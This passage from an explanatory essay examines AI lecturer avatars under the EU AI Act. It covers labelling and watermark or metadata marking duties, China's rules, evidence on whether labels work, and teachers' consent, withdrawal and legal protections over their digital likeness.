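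Wu's free workflow, which combines OpenVoice and Ditto, is harder to classify. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to the developers of components, such as a model or tool that isn't a complete system. Each program could be considered a component because neither turns a script and a photograph into a clip by itself, but each produces finished audio or video. If a university's IT department combined them into a service for staff under the university's name, the university would probably become the provider and have to add the marks itself.

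### Dates and fines

The duties to label deep fakes and to mark the output of new systems both began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, software already on the market before that date had until 2 December to add marks. A clip made with such software in October may lawfully lack a mark, so a missing mark proves very little about how it was made.

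Deep fakes made before 2 August need no label, although the Commission encourages adding one. The lecturer could legally keep using an unlabelled clip made in June. If she generated a new version that gave this semester's deadline, she would have to label it.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000. The authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. Each member state decides how far its public bodies, which include many universities, can be fined.

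### Five lecture clips

If a university publishes five clips, the provider has to mark all of them, because the marking duty covers synthetic video and audio in general, not only deep fakes. Whether the clips also need a visible label is less straightforward.

| Clip | Visible label needed? | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic copy of the lecturer | Yes | Students may already expect an avatar |
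| Invented but realistic lecturer | Yes, on the Commission's reading | The Act refers to "existing" persons |
| Cartoon lecturer | Usually not | The voice may be a clone |
| Filmed lecture, translated, with altered lips | Probably | The guidelines contain no such example |
| Revived historical figure | Probably | Viewers may know that it can't be a recording |

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a realistic avatar of a real lecturer is very likely a deep fake. One of the guidelines' examples of a deep fake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive who congratulates employees on their work and the company's results. The audience is internal, the message is harmless, and nothing in the example suggests that the executive objected. An avatar of a lecturer welcoming her students is nearly the same case. A university could try to avoid the labelling duty by announcing in the first week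 that all its short videos use avatars, since students would then not expect recordings. But some students will miss the announcement, and a label takes only one line of text.

The labelling rules cover an invented lecturer only if the law is read broadly. An ordinary reader would say that somebody who has never existed is not an existing person, and a court might hesitate to approve a fine on any other reading. The Commission answers that the Act aims to prevent deception, and that a plausible stranger can deceive people as well as a copy of a real person can. The synthetic commentators in the German-language YouTube network are good evidence for this. A university would be unwise to count on a court accepting the narrower reading.

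A drawn lecturer doesn't look like a recording of anybody, but audio alone can be a deep fake. The Commission gives cloned voices of podcast presenters as an example. If the cartoon speaks with a clone of the lecturer's voice, students may reasonably think that she recorded the narration. A cloned voice for a fictional character needs no label when nobody is misled about who is speaking. The university could therefore use a stock voice, or say at the start that the voice is synthetic.

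The translated lecture is the least certain of the five. The lecturer did explain those ideas, but not in Portuguese. The guidelines exempt a radio broadcast cleaned up with AI, provided the words and the way of speaking stay the same. A translation changes the words, and lip editing hides the change. AI translation of text counts as minor editing and needs no mark, but realistic speech in a particular person's voice does need one. These examples suggest that the clip needs a label, such as "Translated from English; voice and lip movements generated by AI". Ordinary dubbing in a different voice over unedited video would probably not be a deep fake, because viewers can see and hear that it is a translation.

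An avatar of Marie Curie explaining radioactivity may falsely appear authentic to children, who may not know that she left no such video. Most adults do know, so one could argue that it doesn't falsely appear authentic to them, but they may still take the script for her own words. The Commission also lists digital copies of dead actors among the uses likely to mislead an audience.

Deployers must still disclose deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A feature film about Curie could qualify for this lighter duty, but a lesson would probably need the standard label, because the informative purpose prevails when content is both informative and creative.

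None of these five avatars answers questions. If an avatar does answer questions, its provider must also ensure that students know, by the time the conversation begins, that they are interacting with AI.

### The code of practice

The Act does not specify how to mark a file. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June, sets out a voluntary method. Companies that follow it have a recognised way of showing that they comply with the Act, while others must show it by their own means.

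Providers who sign the code add at least two layers of marking to video, because no single technique is good enough yet. One layer is signed metadata, information attached to the file that reveals later tampering. The other is a watermark, a faint pattern in the picture or sound. A single layer is enough in a few cases, such as plain text, which can't carry metadata.

They must also offer a free detection tool that shows whether a clip came from their system. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but not researchers, fact-checkers or educational institutions. The tool must delete an uploaded clip immediately after checking it. At present, someone with a suspicious video may have to try one company's tool after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their tools work together, for example through a public signal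 in the file that identifies which tool to use.

The code makes it optional to use detectors that look for signs of AI other than deliberate marks. Bontcheva and colleagues state that these detectors were not mature enough to meet the Act's standards, which fits the detectors' poor results on recent fakes.

For deployers, the code covers the design and placement of visible labels, and an annex provides a public EU icon. Under the Commission's guidelines, a label has to be clear from the first exposure, so a note in the terms of use is not enough. If people are likely to start watching in the middle, the deployer should repeat the label. An icon alone might leave viewers unsure what is synthetic, as YouTube's general notice did on the German-language videos. For a lecture, I would pair the icon with words such as "The speaker in this video is AI-generated".

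According to the European Commission (2026), 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 103 of them for the part on marking and 219 for the part on labels. The avatar company Synthesia has signed the part on marking. HeyGen, whose program appeared in the German network's accidental production video, is not on the list, though it may comply by other means.

### How a watermark works

A simple watermark adds a secret pattern to the brightness of the pixels. Write x_i for the original brightness of pixel i, on a scale from 0 to 255. A secret key generates a value w_i for each pixel, either +1 or −1, in an order that looks random. The program then publishes

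y_i = x_i + a·w_i,

where a is the strength of the mark. With a = 1, each pixel becomes one step lighter or darker, which nobody will see.

The detector has the same key. It multiplies each pixel by its value in the pattern and takes the average over all N pixels:

r = (1/N) Σ y_i·w_i.

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so r is close to 0. In a marked one, r is close to a, because w_i·w_i is always 1. The random variation in r is about s/√N, where s is the spread of the pixel values after the detector has filtered out large, smooth areas.

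For a frame of 512 by 512 pixels with s = 20, √N is 512 and the random variation is 20 ÷ 512 ≈ 0.04. The mark, at 1, is about 26 times as large. If compression destroys four-fifths of the mark, the remaining 0.2 is still about five times the random variation. An unmarked frame would reach that level by chance about once in 3.5 million tries.

Cropping causes a different problem. If the picture shifts by even one pixel, the detector multiplies each pixel by the wrong value and the sum falls to about 0. The detector must first work out how the picture has moved. Modern systems replace the fixed pattern with neural networks, trained on cropped and compressed examples so that they can handle both changes.

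### How signed metadata works

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is the usual form of signed metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers it the only technology that meets the code's description. It works in four steps:

1. The avatar program writes a record, called a manifest, which states that AI generated the clip.
2. It computes a hash of the content, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the content.
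3. It signs the manifest, including the hash, with a private key that only the provider should have.
4. A viewer's software uses the matching public key to check the signature, then recomputes the hash and compares the two.

Checking the hashes reveals an altered picture, and checking the signature reveals a forged manifest. Neither check is possible if someone deletes the manifest.

| What happens to the clip | Watermark | Signed metadata |
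|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the file unchanged | Survives | Survives |
| A platform compresses it | Usually survives | Lost or invalid, unless the platform preserves the record and signs the new version |
| Someone crops it | Survives if the detector can realign the picture | Lost or invalid, unless the editing program adds a new signed record |
| Someone films the screen | May survive | Lost |
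| Another AI model redraws the frames | Often lost | Lost |

In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description. People can also remove watermarks deliberately. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did so with little visible damage by adding noise to marked pictures and having an AI model rebuild them.

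Of the two layers, the watermark is better at surviving ordinary processing, while the signature is harder to forge. Forgery matters because a politician could copy an AI watermark onto a genuine recording and then dismiss the recording as fake. On a lecturer's own computer, though, the signing key may not be secure, and the code makes an exception for such cases.

Metadata can also reveal too much about the teacher who made a video, though a mark needs to identify only the software. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, criticised an earlier draft of the code because its measure on signed metadata had no privacy safeguards. In the final version, that measure encourages providers to add detail only if it isn't privacy-sensitive.

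### China's labelling rules

China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025 and give more of the labelling work to service providers. A service that generates faces or voices must normally put a visible label on its output, whereas the EU leaves this to the deployer. The service must also add metadata with its name or code and a reference number for the content. Watermarks are encouraged but optional, so the European code goes further on this point.

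A national standard requires the text of a video label to be at least 5% as high as the picture's shorter side and to stay on screen for at least two seconds. If that side is 1,080 pixels, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high. A user can ask for a file without a visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

Platforms must also label a video as AI-generated if its metadata shows that AI made it. If there is no metadata but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform must label the video as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither, but the platform finds signs of AI, it must label the video as suspected AI-generated. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, with no general exemption for hobbyists.

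China's rules would catch more of the unlabelled clips that private individuals post, but they would also put labels on many harmless ones, probably including the cartoon lecturer. The "suspected" category depends on detectors, so a teacher's real recording of her lecture could be labelled as suspected synthetic. I think the European approach suits teachers better, but China's is stronger when the uploader doesn't intend to cooperate.

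### Whether labels work

Labels are often missing. In 2025, Indicator posted AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of the 516 posts.

People may overlook a label. In *Going Native* (2016), Wojdynski and Evans showed 242 people a labelled advertisement written as an article, and only 17 recognised it as advertising. In a second experiment, which tracked readers' eyes, about 90% looked at the label when it was in the middle of the article, compared with 40% when it was at the top. Both experiments tested advertising labels on text, but the results suggest that viewers will be more likely to notice a label next to the lecturer's face than one above the video.

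Labels that people notice tend to reduce belief in true and false content alike. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Participants seemed to assume that AI had done all the work. A lecturer can correct that assumption by stating what the software did and who wrote the script.

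A false message can also influence people who believe the label on it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Despite an explicit warning that the video was fake, most participants relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers caution that their task design may explain part of the result. Still, the finding is a reason to remove an impersonation rather than only label it.

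The remaining worry is that people will trust whatever has no label. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU. When AI-generated pictures were labelled, people found false claims with human-made pictures more credible. The labels also made claims shown with AI-generated pictures less credible, even when the claims were true.

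These experiments used headlines, still pictures and staged confessions, but no lectures. Students' reactions to disclosure were similarly mixed. The evidence suggests that a clear label has modest effects: it informs people who want to know and makes the content somewhat less persuasive.

### When only honest people add labels

One objection is that the lecturer will label her clip but the stranger will not. The law would then burden honest users, make their videos less credible, and leave fraudulent ones looking like ordinary recordings.

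In the earlier example, a university has 10,000 lecture videos, of which 2,000 are approved avatar clips and 10 are impersonations. Without labels, 79.9% of the videos that look like recordings are real recordings. If every honest teacher labels their avatar clips, 99.9% of the unlabelled videos are real recordings. Viewers would then be right to trust unlabelled videos more, but they would also be more likely to believe the ten impersonations.

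But the stranger has less control over the machine-readable mark, because the provider adds it. Suppose that six of the ten impersonations come from programs that add marks, and that the marks survive. The university can search for videos with a mark but no visible label. If 5% of the honest teachers forgot their labels, the search finds 100 of their clips and 6 impersonations, so about 6% of the results are misuse. If only 1% forgot, it finds 20 of their clips and the same 6 impersonations, so the share rises to 23%. For a perfect detector of synthetic video, the share would be 0.5%. Impersonations therefore become easier to find as more honest teachers label their clips, even if no impersonator does.

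A check for the marks would miss the other four impersonations. Their makers might have used open-source software and deleted the part that adds marks, or redrawn the frames to remove them. A determined criminal can do this fairly easily. Many people who run low-budget channels for advertising income probably won't bother, at least until platforms start acting on the marks.

The labelling duty also makes cases simpler for authorities, who only have to show that a political video is a deep fake without a proper label, not that it is false. This would help with opinion videos such as those in the German-language network, if anyone could identify the operators. But many of those videos already carried YouTube's notice, so the dispute might be about whether the notice was clear enough.

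The stranger could comply with Article 50 by writing "AI-generated" across the investment clip in large letters, and still use the lecturer's face and voice to sell a fraudulent scheme. The European Commission stresses that a label does not make unlawful content lawful, and the lecturer could rely on other laws against him. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further for sexual images. It bans AI systems meant for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and its recitals call for reliable means of collecting and proving that consent, which Article 50 does not require for a lecture.

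## Consent to a digital copy of a teacher

Suppose the lecturer's university likes her welcome clip and asks for a digital copy of her face and voice so that its media team can make more videos. Students could learn from a label that software had made the videos, but not whether she had agreed. The one-sentence consent form permits the university to use her digital likeness "for educational purposes". She would be glad to have her statistics course updated, but she doesn't know what else the form would allow.

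Other lecturers are getting similar requests. Several universities have begun trying digital clones of their teachers, according to Times Higher Education's *‘I can speak to students 24 hours a day’* (2026). Velasco's *The time of avatars in the classroom has arrived* (2026) reports that Harvard Business School sells a $699 online programme in which start-up founders practise pitches on avatars of seven professors. At Gies College of Business in Illinois, 12 teachers have a cloned voice or a full video avatar, according to Zhang Jiaxin (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*.

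### What she would be signing

At Gies, a teacher spends 30 minutes in a studio once, and the resulting avatar can present her course in several languages, according to Poets&Quants' *My avatar teaches in any language* (2025). Suppose the lecturer does the same, and her university makes ten short lessons in six languages, with a new version every year for five years. That comes to

10 × 6 × 5 = 300 videos

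from half an hour of her time. If she had filmed the ten lessons herself, she would have known every sentence in them. The table compares the one-sentence form with a narrower agreement that she might reasonably accept.

| Question | "For educational purposes" | A narrower agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which courses? | Any, including ones she has never taught | Her statistics course |
| Who approves the words? | Nobody in particular | She approves each script before the software runs |
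| Which languages? | Any | English and Portuguese, with a named reviewer for the Portuguese |
| For how long? | No limit | Two years, then a new agreement |
| What is she paid? | Nothing beyond her salary | A fee for the session and another for each year of use |
| What if she leaves? | Unclear | No new videos after her last day, and the old ones come down when that year's course ends |
| What if she dies? | Unclear | No new videos, and a person she has chosen decides about the old ones |

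The teacher's approval of the words matters most, because it protects her even if one of the other answers is too loose. It is harder to arrange for languages she can't read. Martin Ebner and Sandra Schön of Graz University of Technology made courses with avatars of themselves in languages including Spanish and Portuguese. They write in the European University Association's *Artificial intelligence is creating impressive teaching avatars but also ethical dilemmas* that colleagues and students then praised their language skills. Viewers who think a lecturer speaks fluent Portuguese will also assume she chose the words.

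A teacher can't approve every sentence of an avatar that answers questions. The student newspaper Felix reports in *Business School considers “AI avatars” of teaching staff* that Imperial Business School in London has tested such avatars of consenting professors, which it built from existing course recordings. Omar Merlo, one of the professors, told the newspaper that students get an answer "from somebody who has written the slides". Merlo wrote the slides, but software composes the answer, so he can approve only the course material and the range of topics beforehand. The school can read anonymous transcripts of the conversations, and an agreement could give the professor the same access, along with the power to switch the avatar off.

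Pay is hard to set because the university is buying something between a day's work and a permanent asset. Under the Hollywood actors' 2023 agreement with the studios, a studio that makes a replica during an actor's employment and uses it to perform new scenes generally pays the actor for the days she would have needed to perform them herself. A university could similarly pay for the teaching hours that an avatar replaces. This works well for a new course, but poorly for a translation that the lecturer could never have recorded.

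### Policies written for recordings

Most universities already have rules about recorded lectures, and an administrator may assume that these also cover avatars. The University of Exeter's *Digital Learning Resources Policy* (2025) is a fairly careful example. Staff who appear in teaching videos they make as part of their job "are deemed to have given their consent". They keep their performers' rights (rights in a recorded performance) but grant the university a free licence to use them, including for commercial purposes. The licence lasts five years after the end of the academic year in which they made the recording. A video from October 2026 would remain under licence until summer 2032, although a separate rule requires the university to delete recordings after five years.

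The policy does not mention AI copies. Its terms are tolerable for a recording because the performance is finished, and a lecturer who licenses an hour on regression licenses only that hour. The same five-year licence for an avatar would cover lectures that nobody has written yet. It would be a mistake to treat "deemed" consent to a recording as consent to an avatar.

Owning the recording does not settle the question of consent either. In April 2026, Arizona State University quietly launched Atomic, a $5-a-month service that uses AI to cut up lecture videos and assemble the pieces into short courses. Christopher Hanlon, a literature professor, tried it and was "pretty surprised to see myself looking back at me", he told The Arizona Republic. The video, just over a minute long, combined his clip with other professors' work, and he thought nobody could have learned the subject from it. Most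 of the academics interviewed for 404 Media's *University Professors Disturbed to Find Their Lectures Chopped Up* said the university had not notified them. The university replied that Atomic was an early pilot and did not answer the Republic's question about whether it had consulted staff. United Campus Workers of Arizona's *Official Statement on ASU Atomic* (2026) called on the university to abandon the project.

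The policy of the Arizona Board of Regents (2018), which oversees the state's public universities, gives the board ownership of the intellectual property that employees create in the course of their work. The University of Arizona's *Intellectual Property Policy* confirms that this includes video lectures. So the university may well have had the right to reuse Hanlon's recordings. But Atomic did not generate his face or make him appear to say anything new. Copyright in a lecture lets its owner copy and edit it, but that right does not readily extend to generating a video of the lecturer giving another one. Hanlon's complaint also shows how much a university can distort a teacher's work using only sentences he really spoke.

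### What staff have negotiated

The clearest staff agreement on likeness comes from the University of Michigan. For 2025 to 2029, the university may not use AI to reproduce an employee's voice or likeness "for any use without the Employee's written consent", as quoted by AFT (2026), an American teachers' union. The agreement covers librarians, archivists and curators, but not Michigan's lecturers, whom the same union represents under a separate contract. A summary in the National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining's *Examples of Memoranda of Understanding* (2026) omits the exception for written consent, making the clause look like a complete ban.

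A contract article proposed by the California Faculty Association (2025) goes further. It would make freedom from AI reproduction of one's image and likeness part of a teacher's intellectual property. By contrast, in talks with a campus union, Harvard University rejected the union's proposed language and claimed the right to use AI "in its sole discretion", with concerns going to a committee for discussion (*Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The memo concerns AI in general, and nothing suggests that Harvard has copied anyone's face against their will. But under a clause like that, an employee who objects to an avatar would have to seek protection elsewhere.

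The University of Newcastle in Australia tells staff in its *Teaching and research* guidance not to clone a voice or likeness without explicit written consent, which matches Wu's advice to individual teachers. According to Zhang Jiaxin, teachers at Gies agree beforehand, can review what the avatar presents and can withdraw their authorisation.

Written consent is a good minimum, but the lecturer's one-sentence form would satisfy the Michigan clause even though she would be consenting to nearly everything.

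### Whether she can refuse

Times Higher Education's *Deepfakes are coming for higher education* (2024) raised the question of what academics would do if an avatar became a condition of employment. A university can put pressure on staff even by asking for their consent. A lecturer on a fixed-term contract may wonder whether the head of department who sent the consent form will also decide on her renewal, a worry that a professor with a permanent post doesn't have.

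Under European data protection law, a recognisable face or voice is personal data, and consent to its use is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, doubts that employees can usually refuse their employer freely, but it allows exceptions. In one of its examples, a film crew will be recording in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for consent. Those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day and are not penalised, so the others' consent can be valid.

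A comparable option for a lecturer would be another way to do the same job, such as a voice-over, a stock avatar or subtitles, with no extra work and no penalty for choosing it. Exeter's policy on recordings falls somewhat short of this, because staff who opt out of being recorded have to explain how they will provide replacement material of the same quality. The requirement is understandable, since students need the material, but it makes refusing more work than agreeing.

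Instead of relying on consent, an employer might argue that it needs the avatar to perform the employment contract, or that it has a legitimate interest in using one. Both arguments may work for an ordinary recording of a scheduled class, but they look weak for a synthetic copy, because the university could teach the course without it.

A union can help reduce the imbalance by negotiating terms before any teacher has to decide whether to consent. It can also raise questions that a nervous employee would not. In a survey by the American Association of University Professors, cited by Zhang Jiaxin, 71% of respondents said administrators mainly drove the introduction of such technology, with too little involvement from teachers. The terms of an avatar programme are likely to be better if teachers see them before recording is arranged.

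### Withdrawal, departure and death

A teacher may sign a consent form and change her mind a year later. Under European law, she can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful, and its practical effect depends on who holds the copies.

| What exists | Who controls it | What withdrawal can do |
|---|---|---|
| The option to make new videos | The university and the avatar company | Stop it the same day |
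| The avatar and voice model | The avatar company | Require deletion, though backups may take longer |
| The studio recording | The university | Require deletion |
| Finished lessons on the course site | The university | Remove them, perhaps after a replacement is ready |
| Students' downloads and reposted clips | Other people | Very little |

The first row is the most valuable and the easiest to enforce. A sensible agreement would let her stop new videos immediately, without giving a reason, and give the university a fixed period to replace the old ones. Without that period, a student could lose half a course in the week before an exam, and the university would have a good argument for resisting every withdrawal. The university also has to consider withdrawal when it chooses software, because many public avatar tools may keep what people upload, according to Newcastle.

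Teachers who leave need a separate rule because a former employee has less influence and more reason to object. When David Shrier left a university where he had taught, it went on using his face and recorded videos to promote an online course, without paying him. Velasco reports that he had to hire a lawyer to get them taken down. He now teaches at Imperial and has an avatar there, called Davatar, but says that his name and image now belong to him. The videos his old employer used were real recordings of things he had said. With an avatar, it could have made him appear to praise a course he had never seen, while he was teaching a competing one.

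Under Exeter's policy, recordings of someone who leaves the university stay available until the licence ends, unless the university removes them earlier. Leavers can ask for early removal, and the university considers each request. Permission to generate new material with a teacher's avatar should end on the teacher's last day of employment, because after that nobody can expect the teacher to check the scripts.

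Universities have already used recorded lectures after the lecturer's death. In 2021, a student at Concordia University in Montreal wanted to email the art historian François-Marc Gagnon, whose recorded lectures he was watching for an online course. He looked Gagnon up and found that he had died in 2019. An avatar of Gagnon could have answered such an email.

Families sometimes make digital copies of dead relatives out of love. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard discussion that included Stacey Wales, whose family created an AI version of her late brother to deliver a statement in court. A university would usually have a more practical motive for copying a lecturer. Since the EU's data protection regulation does not cover the dead, and national rules vary, the lecturer should state in the agreement whether her copy may be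 used after her death. If she has not, it is safest to assume that she did not consent to its teaching after she dies.

### How avatar companies check consent

An avatar company can refuse to build a copy until the person shown has agreed. HeyGen and Synthesia, two of the largest, require a recorded consent statement for a custom video avatar. A typical check works as follows:

1. The person reads a set statement aloud on camera, ideally with a code that the company has just generated.
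2. Speech recognition confirms that she said the right words.
3. The software reduces her face in the statement to a list of numbers, u, and her face in the footage for the avatar to another list, v. It does the same for the voice.
4. It compares the lists, for example with the formula s = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|), which gives 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. If s is above a chosen threshold, the company treats the two people as the same.
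5. A member of staff may look at doubtful cases, and some services also check an identity document.

The fresh code stops somebody from using an old recording of her, but not from imitating her live. A good voice clone is close to the real voice on the kind of measure the check uses. An impostor could in principle combine one with a live face swap to read out the statement in her place. Companies can add tests for whether a live person is on camera, but these face the same difficulties as deepfake detectors on video calls.

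Many services have asked for little proof of consent. In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Four of them had no technical means of confirming that the speaker had agreed. Users only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had safeguards that made unauthorised cloning harder. The companies may have changed their procedures since, but a service that says it requires consent may only require the user, rather than the speaker, to tick a box.

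Even an excellent check establishes only that the teacher agreed to have an avatar. If the university's account lets the whole media team use the avatar, the company will see an authorised customer using an authorised face. Companies also moderate scripts, using software to look for banned subjects and people to review some of the results. This may catch an investment fraud, but it won't catch an innocent lesson for a course she had excluded, because the moderator has never seen her agreement. The better solution is for the software to send her each script for approval before it generates anything.

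Downloadable programs such as OpenVoice and Ditto have no enforceable consent check, because users run them without going through a company and can delete any check from the code. There is also no account to close if the lecturer later objects. The university can promise not to use these programs, and it can keep her studio recording away from people who might.

### Actors who licensed their faces

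The weakness of asking performers for consent only once became obvious when supporters of governments started using stock avatars. These are ready-made copies of real performers, and any customer of an avatar company can make them speak. In early 2023, Synthesia's avatars appeared in videos urging people to support the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Others posed as newsreaders for an invented English-language channel that praised Venezuela's economy, and for "Wolf News", which promoted the interests of the Chinese Communist Party.

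The Guardian later found some of the people whose faces were used. Mark Torres, a creative director in London, had not seen the video of his likeness endorsing the Burkinabe junta until the newspaper showed it to him. The likeness of Dan Dewhirst, an actor, had been used for one of the Venezuelan newsreaders. Both men had agreed to let Synthesia make an avatar of them and to let strangers write its words. They had expected it to appear in training videos and advertisements, and neither had agreed to political propaganda.

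The customers had broken the company's content rules, although in a narrow sense they had stolen nothing, since the performers had signed to give the company permission and the customers had paid for an account. Those rules were the performers' only protection against having their digital copies say whatever a customer typed. The performers could do little about the misuse because they had no way of seeing the scripts.

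Synthesia banned the accounts it identified, restricted news-style videos to vetted business customers, expanded its moderation staff and put more emphasis on checking scripts before generating a video. It also began giving some of its actors shares in the company. The first changes address the misuse directly, but the company still decides which videos to allow. The shares make the arrangement fairer to the actors but don't let them veto videos that use their likenesses.

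A lecturer is in a better position than a stock actor because her university has far fewer customers for her likeness. But she is easier to harm, since viewers know her name. Every student on her course would recognise her, whereas few people who saw the Burkina Faso video would have recognised Torres.

### Four legal routes

Laws on likeness differ in what they protect and in how far they have got.

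| Law | Status | Most useful to the lecturer for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation | In force since 2018 | Challenging forced consent and withdrawing | Does not cover the dead |
| Danish proposal on imitations | Draft published in July 2025, with a planned start on 31 March 2026 | Having realistic imitations removed | Depends on the final text |
| California's AB 2602 | In force since 1 January 2025 | Escaping a vague contract | Covers only some replacements of her work |
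| US NO FAKES Act | Bill that cleared a Senate committee on 18 June 2026 | Suing over a replica anywhere in the country | A committee vote does not make it law |

The European regulation is the strongest of these against a teacher's own employer. It helps her less against an anonymous YouTuber, because she would first have to find that person.

Denmark's government proposed using copyright law to let anyone, famous or not, object when others share realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, filling the gap that data protection leaves. A teacher could demand removal and seek compensation under ordinary rules, but the draft created no new criminal penalty. Anyone relying on it would need to check whether parliament has passed it, and with what changes.

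In the United States, protection depends largely on the state. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which mainly stops others from using a person's identity commercially, and Tennessee extended its law to imitations of voices in 2024. California's AB 2602 is more relevant to a lecturer. It makes a contract term on digital replicas unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work she would otherwise have done in person, the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and neither a lawyer nor a suitable union agreement protected her in the negotiations.

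The phrase "for educational purposes" is probably not specific enough, so if she signed the form alone, the term could be unenforceable when the university used it to replace her ordinary lectures. But because she doesn't speak Portuguese, the university could argue that a Portuguese lecture is not work she would otherwise have done in person, so the law doesn't apply to it. A term is unenforceable only if all three conditions are met, so a clear and detailed contract is enforceable even if she had no lawyer and the terms are bad.

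The NO FAKES Act would create a national intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The bill would require platforms to remove replicas that the person shown had not licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, says it should protect students and "everyday Americans" as well as artists (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

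A teacher who owns this right can also sign it away. The 2025 version of the bill addressed this by limiting a licence granted by a living adult to ten years and requiring a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the uses. That limit is better than none, although ten years is a long time for a lecturer on a one-year contract.

### The free-expression objection

Giving people a strong right over their likeness could let them suppress criticism. A satirist may want a realistic imitation of a minister, and a documentary maker may want to reconstruct a meeting that nobody filmed. Neither is likely to get permission from the person who would look foolish. If the law required consent for every realistic imitation, powerful people would have the most reason to refuse and the most money to enforce their refusal.

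Denmark's proposal exempts parody, satire and social criticism, but not an imitation that amounts to disinformation and seriously endangers other people's rights or interests. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act exempted various uses in news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody. Students who make a synthetic video of their lecturer banning pie charts should be safe under either proposal, at least if viewers can tell it is a joke.

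The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argues that the exceptions are inadequate because a platform facing liability will remove a video when somebody complains, whether or not an exception applies. This criticism is fair. An exception helps the students in court, but they are unlikely to hire a lawyer over a joke, and YouTube's complaint procedures already cause them a similar problem. A quick way to restore lawful videos, with a penalty for knowingly false complaints, would address much of the objection.

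The objection is weak against the lecturer's own demands. Her university can criticise her or report on her without using her face, and it can publish the same statistics lesson with another presenter. Requiring it to ask her first, and to say exactly what it is asking for, barely restricts public debate.
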